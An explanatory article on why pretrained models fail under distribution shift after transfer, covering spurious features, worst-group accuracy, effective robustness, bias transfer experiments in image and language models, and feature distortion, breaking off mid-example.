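# Robustness failures when pretrained models are transferred to new domains

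## Transfer learning, distribution shift and spurious features

Transfer learning means adapting a model from one task to another instead of training a new one from scratch, with random initial weights. A developer takes a network already trained on a large body of data and continues training it on a much smaller set of labelled examples of the new task. This usually takes less computation than training from scratch and gives higher accuracy. But the adapted model can fail in use even if it scores well on an ordinary test, because the test examples resemble its training data and the inputs it receives in use may not. A model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate under such a change of conditions.

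### From source model to adapted model

Pretraining, the compute-intensive first stage, sets the network's weights by training on the source data. For image models, this has often been ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with the objects in them. The resulting source model has two parts. The encoder (every layer but the last) turns an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the features. The head (the last layer) turns the features into a prediction, in the simplest case through a weighted sum, Wφ(x) + b. An ImageNet head has one output for each ImageNet category, so it cannot be used for a target task such as telling tumour tissue from healthy tissue. The developer replaces it with a new head and trains on the fine-tuning data, the labelled examples of the target task.

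Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains only the new head's parameters, W and b, so the source model's features stay unchanged. The head can give a feature zero weight, but it can't repair a poor feature or supply a missing one. Full fine-tuning starts from the source model's weights and trains every layer. It can repair poor features and add missing ones, but it can also overwrite features worth keeping. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) notes that full fine-tuning typically gives higher accuracy than linear probing on new examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data.

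### Three distributions

A low error on a held-out test set shows only that a model performs well on further samples from the same distribution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) starts from this limit. Transfer learning involves three distributions, any two of which can differ: the source data, the fine-tuning data and the deployment data, meaning the inputs the adapted model receives in use.

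Source data and fine-tuning data differ almost by design. A developer may adapt a model trained on photographs of everyday objects to satellite images or medical scans. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite work in which ImageNet models were good starting points for both. A difference between fine-tuning data and deployment data is the more familiar worry. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a tumour detector that is trained on tissue slides from one hospital and performs poorly at another.

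The remaining pair, source data and deployment data, is easy to overlook because the developer has usually not examined the source data. Tennis balls are an ImageNet category, so an ImageNet model treats a tennis ball in an image as strong evidence about the label. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, has no such category. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report a finding by Salman and colleagues that a model pretrained on ImageNet stays highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, while a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch is not very sensitive to them. If tennis balls appeared in the deployment data, the pretrained model would do worse, even though nothing in the fine-tuning data pointed to the problem.

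### Kinds of shift

Statisticians sort such mismatches by which part of a probability distribution changes. Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. The pictures look different, but a picture of a cat still gets the label "cat".

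**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. The true rate may exceed 5%, because the classifier learned the August base rate and so underestimates the probability of pneumonia in uncertain cases.

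The third possibility is a change in P(Y | X) itself, usually called concept shift or concept drift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of the word for a soft drink, which varies by region across the United States, so the same drink can have a different correct label in each region. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes this as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since P(Y | X) is what a classifier estimates. It can also be impossible to detect from unlabelled data. If the correct label for cat pictures changed to "dog" and the pictures stayed the same, no amount of unlabelled deployment data would reveal the change.

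These categories can overlap. If the X-ray classifier's only input were whether the patient coughs, an epidemic would raise P(pneumonia | cough), so a label shift would also change the relation between input and label. Changes in this relation are also hard to define for entirely new inputs. If a cartoon could never occur among the photographs, P(Y | X) has no value for it under the photograph distribution and cannot be compared between the two domains. *General Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that the standard definition fails in this case and replaces it with a comparison between pairs. Optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, matches each input from one side with inputs from the other. The shift is the average difference between the label distributions within these pairs. *General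 Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) also uses such a pairing in its definition and proves that the quantity is well defined.

Whether the inputs are new matters a great deal for pretrained models, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this their main distinction. A shift is *in-support* if every input that could occur in deployment could also reasonably have occurred in the fine-tuning data, so that only the frequencies change. It is *out-of-support* if deployment brings inputs that could not have occurred there. A move from daytime to night-time photographs is out-of-support. A change in how often cats appear indoors is in-support if the fine-tuning data already has cats both indoors and outdoors. Label shift is typically in-support. Covariate shift can be either, and the cartoons above are an out-of-support example. Real shifts tend to be mixtures (some sketches look nearly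 like photographs), so experiments on the distinction have to sort the images first.

### A spurious feature in numbers

An in-support shift can cause errors even though it contains nothing new. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, cats and dogs are equally common in the fine-tuning data, but 90% of the cats appear indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors. A classifier that relies on the background alone, and so labels every indoor scene "cat" and every outdoor scene "dog", is correct on 90% of these photographs. If the correlation is reversed, so that 90% of the cats are outdoors and 90% of the dogs indoors, its accuracy falls to 10%.

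| Group | Photographs before the reversal | Photographs after the reversal | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | 450 | 50 | always right |
| Cats outdoors | 50 | 450 | always wrong |
| Dogs outdoors | 450 | 50 | always right |
| Dogs indoors | 50 | 450 | always wrong |

Before the reversal, the classifier gets 90% of the 1,000 photographs right, but none of the outdoor cats or indoor dogs. After the reversal, it gets 10% right, even though the four kinds of photograph and the number of cats are the same.

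The type of shift in this example depends on what X represents. If X is the whole photograph, this is a covariate shift, because outdoor cats became more common but are still labeled as cats. If X is only the background, P(X) did not change, since half of the scenes are indoors both before and after, but P(cat | indoors) fell from 0.9 to 0.1. The relation between input and label therefore changes for a classifier that uses only the background, but not for one that uses the animal.

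An image's background can be a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data through a correlation that may not hold in deployment. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those created by how the data was collected. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men and recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could easily have separated the two groups by age, hormone levels or diet, but it would have been useless for real patients. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task, since a habitat classifier should rely on the water rather than the bird.

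Ordinary training minimises average error on the fine-tuning data, so it often favours a spurious feature that is more predictive there. Suppose a second classifier relies on the animal's shape and is right 85% of the time in all four groups. It is less accurate than the background classifier on the fine-tuning data, at 85% against 90%, but after the reversal it would be more accurate, at 85% against 10%. More generally, according to the survey, models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

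### Worst-group accuracy

The average of 90% hid the failure, and a breakdown by group exposed it. A group is usually one combination of label and spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy is the minimum over all groups g:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(prediction = Y | group g)

Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any shift that changes only the proportions of the existing groups, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. This is because accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. For the background classifier the lower bound is 0%, which is the accuracy it would have on a deployment population consisting only of outdoor cats.

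These gaps are large in real networks. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network until it fitted the training images almost perfectly, including the rare group. Its accuracy on test images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. For classifying hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with few blond men, accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. A language model judging whether one sentence contradicts another, with words like "never" as the spurious feature, reached 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

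These networks date from 2019, but the test is still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses Waterbirds as its standard illustration, and *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) targets worst-group accuracy. The second paper also considers the extreme case in which a group is entirely missing from the training data. If the training data contains no outdoor cats, for example, an outdoor cat in deployment is a new kind of input, and the shift is out-of-support.

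A weakness of worst-group accuracy is that somebody has to define the groups. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) notes that most methods for addressing spurious correlations assume that at least part of the training data is labeled for the spurious feature. If nobody labeled the feature that matters, such as the make of camera, worst-group accuracy can be misleadingly high.

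### Effective robustness

Comparing two models' robustness to a shift is also difficult, because a model that is more accurate on the standard test set tends to be more accurate on the shifted one too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first. They therefore compare each model's accuracy on the shifted set with the accuracy predicted by its standard score.

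A model's accuracy on examples from a different distribution (its out-of-distribution accuracy) can often be predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted one accuracy against the other. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Across 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection of the ImageNet test set, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variance. Changing the architecture, training for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but rarely off it. Some shifts, including one across tissue slides from several hospitals, show no such line, so in-distribution accuracy can't provide a baseline for the out-of-distribution accuracy to expect.

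The line appears on probit-scaled axes. The probit function Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function Φ of the standard normal distribution; it sends 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2. Accuracy can't go past 100%, so a straight line on the raw percentages could hold only over a limited range, and the rescaling stretches the ends. (Taori and colleagues used the logit, a close relative.) The calculation then has three steps:

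1. Fit a line to the baseline models trained from scratch: Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b.
2. For the model of interest, compute the expected accuracy Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b).
3. Subtract this from the out-of-distribution accuracy the model actually achieves. The difference is its effective robustness.

With a = 1 and b = −0.4, the line maps an in-distribution accuracy of 90% (a probit value of 1.28) to a probit value of 0.88, which is an expected accuracy of about 81% under the shift. If a fine-tuned model with the same 90% in-distribution accuracy scores 85% under the shift, its effective robustness is about 4 points.

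*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that a model can have high effective robustness and still have low accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues found an example in networks trained to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs. On a test of small changes between video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without the special training. Effective robustness also depends on which test set counts as in-distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) raises this as a problem for comparing models with different training data. The problem applies to pretrained models.

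### Three routes to failure

An adapted model may fail in deployment because of the source data, the adaptation or the fine-tuning data, and the remedy depends on which of these caused the failure.

*A bias kept from the source model.* The tennis balls are an example of bias transfer: the source model relied on a feature, and fine-tuning gave it no reason to stop. A model trained from scratch on the same fine-tuning data lacks the fault, which makes it the natural comparison. (Negative transfer, where the source model makes the target error higher than it would be without it, is a separate matter of how well the two tasks fit.)

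In some transfer failures, the source model has useful features, but full fine-tuning damages them. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was 2% more accurate in-distribution and 7% less accurate out-of-distribution. Comparing a fine-tuned model with a linear probe on the same source model can therefore help reveal this damage, because linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged.

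A model can learn a spurious feature from the fine-tuning data, as in the cats and dogs example. The correlation is in the labelled examples, so a model trained on them from scratch is liable to fail in much the same way, and using a better source model does not remove it.

A model can also pick up the same spurious feature from both its source data and its fine-tuning data. For example, a pretrained model that already relies on backgrounds may be fine-tuned on data where the background predicts the label. Comparing it with a model trained from scratch then no longer isolates the cause of that reliance. Separating the two causes requires an experiment that introduces a bias into the source data and keeps the fine-tuning data free of it.

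## How biases of the source model survive fine-tuning

Gradient descent changes a model in response to its errors on the training examples. If a source model relies on a feature that appears in none of the fine-tuning examples, such as tennis balls when fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, that reliance causes no training error. Fine-tuning can therefore leave it in place, and in a linear model it provably does.

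### Directions that the fine-tuning data never touches

Consider a model that outputs w · x, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use this case to motivate their experiments. Let w₀ be the source model's weights and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) the fine-tuning data, with fewer examples than coordinates. The squared error and its gradient are:

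L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The term in brackets is a single number, the model's error on example i, so the gradient is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this sum at each step, so the total change from w₀ is always a weighted sum of training inputs. Using logistic loss instead changes only the number multiplying each input.

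Now split w₀ into a part that lies in the span of the training inputs (the set of all their weighted sums) and a part orthogonal to every one of them. Write P for the projection onto the span. No update has an orthogonal component, so (I − P)w₀ comes through training unchanged. Inside the span, gradient descent with a small enough step size converges to the same best fit from any starting point. Together:

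w_final = w_data + (I − P)w₀

Here w_data depends only on the fine-tuning data. It is also where a model started at zero would end up.

For example, take source weights (2, 3) and a target task in which the correct label is the first coordinate of the input. Suppose every fine-tuning input lies on the first axis, like (1, 0). The source model outputs 2 for this input instead of 1, so the error is 1 and the gradient is (1, 0). With a step size of 0.5, the weights go from (2, 3) to (1.5, 3), then to (1.25, 3), and approach (1, 3). The errors on the training set and on any held-out example from the same axis both go to zero.

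| Starting weights | Weights after fine-tuning | Output on (1, 0), correct label 1 | Output on (1, −2), correct label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, (2, 3) | (1, 3) | 1 | −5 |
| Zero, (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

On the input (1, −2), the model outputs 1 · 1 + 3 · (−2) = −5 because the weight of 3 on the second coordinate is left over from the source model. If the fine-tuning data had included one more example, the input (0, 1) with label 0, the model would have output 3 on it, and training would have brought that weight down to zero. The second coordinate has to be large enough, though. With (0, 0.1) instead, the gradient on the second weight would be a hundred times smaller, and a short training run might barely change the weight.

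### Weight decay, Adam and nonlinear layers

Practical training departs from this setting in several ways, and each weakens the conclusion.

Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than one at each step. In the orthogonal directions, the data does not counteract this shrinkage, so after t steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵗ of the source component remains, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Fine-tuning runs are often short, which limits the shrinkage. With η = λ = 0.01, 10,000 steps would reduce the leftover weight of 3 to about 1.1, but 1,000 steps would only reduce it to 2.7.

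Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. Its updates can therefore leave the span of the training inputs. If every input is a multiple of (2, 1), plain gradient steps point along (2, 1), but Adam's first step is equally long in both coordinates and points along (1, 1) or its opposite. The orthogonal component changes as a result, and it may grow or shrink, because the data contains no information about which would be better. (In the example above, Adam would make no difference, since the gradient's second coordinate is exactly zero.)

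Nonlinear layers are the main reason the linear result does not carry over exactly to deep networks. In a deep network, a feature affects the output through several layers, and training on other features changes those layers too. Suppose one unit responds to both fur and yellow squares. If fur is useless for the target task and fine-tuning lowers the weight on that unit, the square loses influence even though no fine-tuning image contains one. If fur is useful, the square may gain influence. Convolutional networks also apply the same small filters at every position, so a filter that helps to detect a yellow square will respond to yellow petals in the fine-tuning images. Few features of real photographs are strictly orthogonal to everything in a fine-tuning set. The linear result is still a reason to expect biases to persist in deep networks, but experiments are needed to measure how much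 they do.

### A yellow square on ImageNet dogs

Salman and colleagues ran such an experiment with a bias they could control. They added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog categories and left the labels unchanged, so the square became evidence for "dog". They trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the modified dataset, then fine-tuned it on images without squares for target tasks such as recognising aircraft, flowers or food. The control was a ResNet-18 pretrained on unmodified ImageNet.

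The new head has no output for "dog", but the square still changes the features that it receives. To measure the effect, the team borrowed the attack success rate from research on backdoors, which are patterns that an attacker plants in training data to control a model's later output:

attack success rate = P[C(T(x)) ≠ y | C(x) = y]

C is the classifier, T adds the square to image x, and y is the correct label. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and misclassifies 180 of those 900 after the square is added, the rate is 180/900, or 20%. A model with no planted bias can also have a rate above zero because the square hides part of the picture, so the evidence of bias is the difference between the model's rate and the control's.

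With linear probing, the rate was higher than the control's across all target tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the difference but did not remove it. The effect appeared even when only a small fraction of the source images had the square. Adding the square to more images made the source model more sensitive to it, but this sensitivity was not clearly related to that of the adapted model. The strength of a bias in the source model may therefore be a poor guide to how much of it transfers.

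The team then added squares at random across all classes in the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer indicated the class. Full fine-tuning on this de-biased data removed the bias, but linear probing did not fully remove it. One likely reason is that a frozen encoder can combine the square with something useful in a single feature, such as "fur plus square", and the head can only scale that feature up or down.

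The paper's appendix qualifies the result for full fine-tuning. When Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other architectures and CIFAR-10 as the target task, the planted bias transferred in all of them under linear probing, but every network except ResNet-18 was more robust after full fine-tuning. A planted square also does not resemble the biases of ordinary data, so the experiment is evidence only that a feature absent from the fine-tuning data can persist.

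### People, gender and tennis balls

Two further tests used naturally occurring features, though Salman and colleagues selected the source images to exaggerate the correlation. From COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they chose pictures of dogs with people and cats without people. A model trained on these tended to predict "dog" when a person was in view. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs, with no people in the images. The adapted model remained highly sensitive to people, both with linear probing and with full fine-tuning. Weight decay was far too weak to help. Over the run's roughly 100 steps, by the linear formula, it would have shrunk a weight that training did not otherwise change by less than 0.1%.

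For the other test, they trained a model to tell old faces from young ones on CelebA photographs. The source data had 5,000 old faces, 4,000 of them men, and 5,000 young faces, 4,000 of them women. Fine-tuning on 5,000 young and 5,000 old women left the model more likely to predict "old" for a man. They also fine-tuned on data with 20% men and with 50% men, keeping age balanced within each gender. With every fine-tuning set and either method of adaptation, the model was more sensitive to gender than one whose source data had been balanced.

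The orthogonal component can't explain that last result. Both genders appeared in the fine-tuning data, so training a linear model to convergence would have removed the influence of its starting weights along that direction. A plausible explanation is that the source training produced features that mix age with gender, and that 20 epochs on 10,000 faces did not separate them.

Some biases that ImageNet models have without any intervention survive fine-tuning. Pasting a yellow ball or a chain-link pattern onto ImageNet pictures shifted the models' predictions towards "tennis ball" or "chainlink fence". The same shapes were then pasted onto the CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures in each category, so a model that ignores the shapes should spread its predictions about evenly. Models trained from scratch had a roughly even spread, while those fine-tuned from ImageNet skewed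 heavily towards particular categories, with both linear probing and full fine-tuning. The fence had a similar effect on models for birds, flowers, food and scenes, and the tennis ball on models for aircraft, birds and scenes.

These are the most realistic of the experiments because nobody had planted or exaggerated the biases. But the pasted shapes are artificial, and they show only that predictions change on altered pictures. The experiment did not measure how often a stray tennis ball would cause an error in ordinary use.

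### When the fine-tuning data overwrites the bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They used ResNet-50 networks and always trained every layer. One source model had learned to classify faces in CelebA as men or women, which should make it as gender-biased as a source model can be. Three control models had learned to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. The target tasks were to predict 11 other CelebA attributes, each with 1,024 fine-tuning examples.

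The measure of bias was the difference in false positive rate between women and men, for example how much more often a model reports earrings on women without earrings than on men without them. The gender-trained source model led to more bias than the most biased control on four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes), but not on the other seven.

Several conditions separated these cases. *Correlation level* is the share of women among the faces that have the attribute. The further this share is from half, the more a model gains by keeping the gender feature. *Salience* is how easily a network learns one attribute compared with another. To measure it, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network on images in which the attribute and gender always coincided, then tested it on all four combinations to see which it had learned. Source bias had more effect where gender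 was easier to learn than the attribute. In a regression on 22 observations, both conditions had positive effects, with wide 95% intervals that excluded zero.

The number of fine-tuning examples also mattered. For earrings, the gender-trained model and the control became equally biased at around 512 examples. For bags under the eyes, which had a stronger correlation and lower salience, this took around 4,096. But on a COCO subset chosen for strong correlations between objects and gender, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples widened the gap between the two source models. Wang and Russakovsky suspect the models kept benefiting from the gender feature because the data was so skewed.

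They then tried to correct the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one task, women made up 20% of the faces with bags under the eyes in both the fine-tuning and test data. The source model, MoCo, had learned its features without labels. They raised the share of women in the fine-tuning data but did not change the test data. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

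| Share of women among fine-tuning faces with bags under the eyes | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test data | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Reweighting existing examples had a smaller effect, with a difference of −0.17 at a weighted share of 40%. These numbers don't isolate the inherited bias, because the original fine-tuning data was itself skewed towards men. Some of the improvement must therefore come from removing a correlation that any model would have learned from that data.

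A related experiment tested models on objects that look different in different parts of the world. The models were fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from a geographically diverse collection called Dollar Street. A model pretrained on ImageNet then reached 8.4% accuracy on Dollar Street objects (counting a prediction as correct if the right object was among the top five), and one pretrained on more diverse photographs reached 13.1%. Using about a dozen more Dollar Street images, for a 20% share, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining gave.

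### How much frozen layers explain

Wang and Russakovsky think their conclusion differs from Salman and colleagues' because the earlier team froze layers. The earlier results only partly support this explanation.

| Feature the source model relied on | In the fine-tuning data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | Absent | Bias persisted | Persisted, more weakly |
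| Yellow square | Spread evenly over the classes | Persisted in part | Removed |
| People next to dogs | Absent | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender as a sign of age | Women only | Persisted | Persisted |
| Gender as a sign of age | Both genders, age balanced | Persisted | Persisted |
| Tennis ball, chain-link fence | Absent | Persisted | Persisted |

Freezing determines whether the bias survives in one case, when the square is spread evenly over the classes. When the feature was absent from the fine-tuning data, the bias survived full fine-tuning too, as the linear model would suggest. Wang and Russakovsky did not test that situation for gender, because their fine-tuning data always included both men and women. This difference explains most of the disagreement. Full fine-tuning can overwrite a bias if the data contains the feature in informative combinations, but otherwise the data provides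 little information for correcting it. The gender and age results are harder to explain, because balanced data and full fine-tuning were not enough to remove the bias.

*SWiFT* (2025) also reports that full fine-tuning on a balanced dataset reduced bias inconsistently, and concludes that reweighting alone cannot undo strong spurious correlations that a model has already learned. Retraining only the last layer did well in many of the paper's tests and poorly in some. This fits the idea that retraining the last layer helps only if the encoder keeps the useful features separate from the spurious ones.

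*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to combine information across them. In the pretrained model, one head focused on annotations in the corners of 123 chest X-rays, 61.5% of the sample. After full fine-tuning, it still did so in 121 of those images, and the overall rate was 62.5%. After fine-tuning of only the last two layers and the classification head, it did so in 122. The paper attributes this to the annotations being informative in the fine-tuning data as well, so attending to them was still useful. The result is therefore weak evidence for bias transfer, because a model trained from scratch on these X-rays might also have learned to read the corners. It does indicate that a newer architecture and full fine-tuning don't guarantee that such behaviour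 will be removed.

Transfer can also reduce a bias. In *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), fine-tuned models relied slightly less on where things appear in the image than models trained from scratch did. The paper's speculative explanation is that the source and target data had different position biases and the models could not fully readjust.

### Upstream and downstream bias in language models

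The best-known test for language models found little transfer of bias. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the source model by adding random noise to its word embeddings, applying an algorithm that removes bias from the embeddings, or skipping pretraining. If the source model determined the fine-tuned model's bias, these changes should have altered that bias.

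Biases of the source model mostly did not survive fine-tuning. Regardless of the strength of the de-biasing algorithm, the classifier recognised surgeons from their biographies 1.3 times as often when the pronouns were "he/him" as when they were "she/her". The pattern of bias across occupations was almost the same with and without pretraining (correlation 0.93). For toxicity, the correlation was 0.64, and leaving out pretraining modestly lowered the median bias. In a regression, the fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. A 10% rise in the share of "she/her" biographies within an occupation was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of correct classifications for women to those for men. A large change in the source model's bias was associated with a change of about 0.5% in that ratio.

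This agrees with Wang and Russakovsky on where the bias comes from, but less on the remedy. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pattern of bias hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). They point out that resampling changes how often a word occurs but not the sentences around it. A biography can contain many other clues to gender.

One telling test of bias transfer was to delete mentions of identity terms such as "gay" from the toxicity data used for fine-tuning. When all of them were deleted, the correlation with the original pattern of bias fell to 0.09 without pretraining but stayed at 0.93 with it. The fine-tuned model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic although it had seen no labelled comment that contained it. Without such comments, fine-tuning left the term's association from pretraining in place, much like the weight on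 the second coordinate in the linear example. Deleting a sensitive term from the fine-tuning data can therefore preserve the bias it is meant to remove.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reported in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that reducing bias in the source model can make later fine-tuned models less biased. They reduced the bias by fine-tuning the source model, which changes more of the network than correcting its embeddings does.

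Developers often adapt language models newer than RoBERTa by prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bias survives this kind of adaptation in Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the team compared how often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female. They used the same measure before and after adaptation because they suspected that mismatched measures had hidden bias transfer in earlier studies. Across occupations, the correlation between bias before and after adaptation was at least 0.94 for every model. On a question-answering task, it was at least 0.98 for age but at least 0.42 for nationality.

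A high correlation means that the same occupations lean the same way, and by similar relative amounts, though the overall size of the bias may change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the team switched from plain next-word prediction to a prompt with instructions. Sivakumar and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests. The correlation was above 0.98 for Mistral and Falcon, although the bias became somewhat smaller. This comparison is more relevant to fine-tuning, but they make no causal claim, and a shared cause, such as similar stereotypes in both training sets, could produce the same correlation.

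Swapping fine-tuning data between models can better show whether a bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tests this for cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational choice) by training different source models on each other's instruction data. A bias that comes from pretraining should stay with the source model whichever instructions it receives, while one that comes from the instructions should move with them. As its title indicates, the paper concludes that these biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

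### Backgrounds that CLIP learned from web data

Many image systems now start from CLIP models, which are trained to match hundreds of millions of web images with their captions. A CLIP model can classify a picture without any fine-tuning by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a vulture", and choosing the closest. Testing a model this way measures the biases its encoder brings to a target task.

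In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds by looking for large drops in this model, so the selection partly explains its average drop of 30 points. Other CLIP models are a fairer test, and all of them did worse on the unusual backgrounds. With the same training set of about two billion pairs, the drop was 20.0 points for a small model, 16.0 for a medium-sized one and 10.6 for the largest. Data quality also helped, as the medium-sized model had a drop of 9.4 points when trained on a more carefully filtered collection. Going from 400 million to two billion pairs reduced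 the drop by less than two points in the two models where the comparison is possible. Wang and colleagues also found smaller drops in ImageNet models, but that comparison favours ImageNet models because the photographs were picked to be hard for CLIP.

It is unclear how much of the drop is due to the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on backgrounds cannot fully explain it for the models it examined. A vulture in a tree may also differ from one in flight in pose, size in the picture or how much of it is visible. Composite images avoid this problem because they can show the same animal on either background. On Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) measured 88.3% accuracy for OpenAI's CLIP on waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% over land and 90.5% over water. So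 the background itself affects accuracy, and the effect is large for waterbirds.

*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) found that when CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs, it was right on only about 42% of spiders against a beach, which is worse than guessing. The paper argues that CLIP has the features needed to tell the animals apart but uses the background anyway. *From What to How* (2025) is more favourable, finding that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than ordinary linear classifiers and that larger versions do better than smaller ones.

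None of these tests involved fine-tuning on a target task, so they show that the bias exists in the source model but not how much of it would survive adaptation. Removing the bias has proved difficult when developers keep the encoder frozen. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that correct CLIP's features without retraining the encoder, using pictures of cars where both the background and a nearby object were spurious features. Methods that relied on a language model to name the spurious feature did worse than a linear probe with no correction, even when they were given correct descriptions of both features.

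## How fine-tuning damages useful pretrained features

Fine-tuning leaves the encoder unchanged in directions outside the span of the fine-tuning data, so unwanted biases can survive there, as do useful features. But the head is also trained, and it fits only the features that changed. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, by Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, calls the encoder's uneven change "feature distortion". This distortion can make a fully fine-tuned model less accurate under distribution shift than a linear probe on the same source model.

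### A two-dimensional example

In a simple example, the inputs are (x₁, x₂) and the correct label is x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1). The encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by a number v, so the model's overall weights are (vb₁, vb₂). Pretraining has produced the encoder (b₁, b₂) = (0.71, 0.71), which is perfect because a head of v = 1.41 gives overall weights of (1, 1). Every fine-tuning input lies on the first axis, such as (1, 0), which has label 1.

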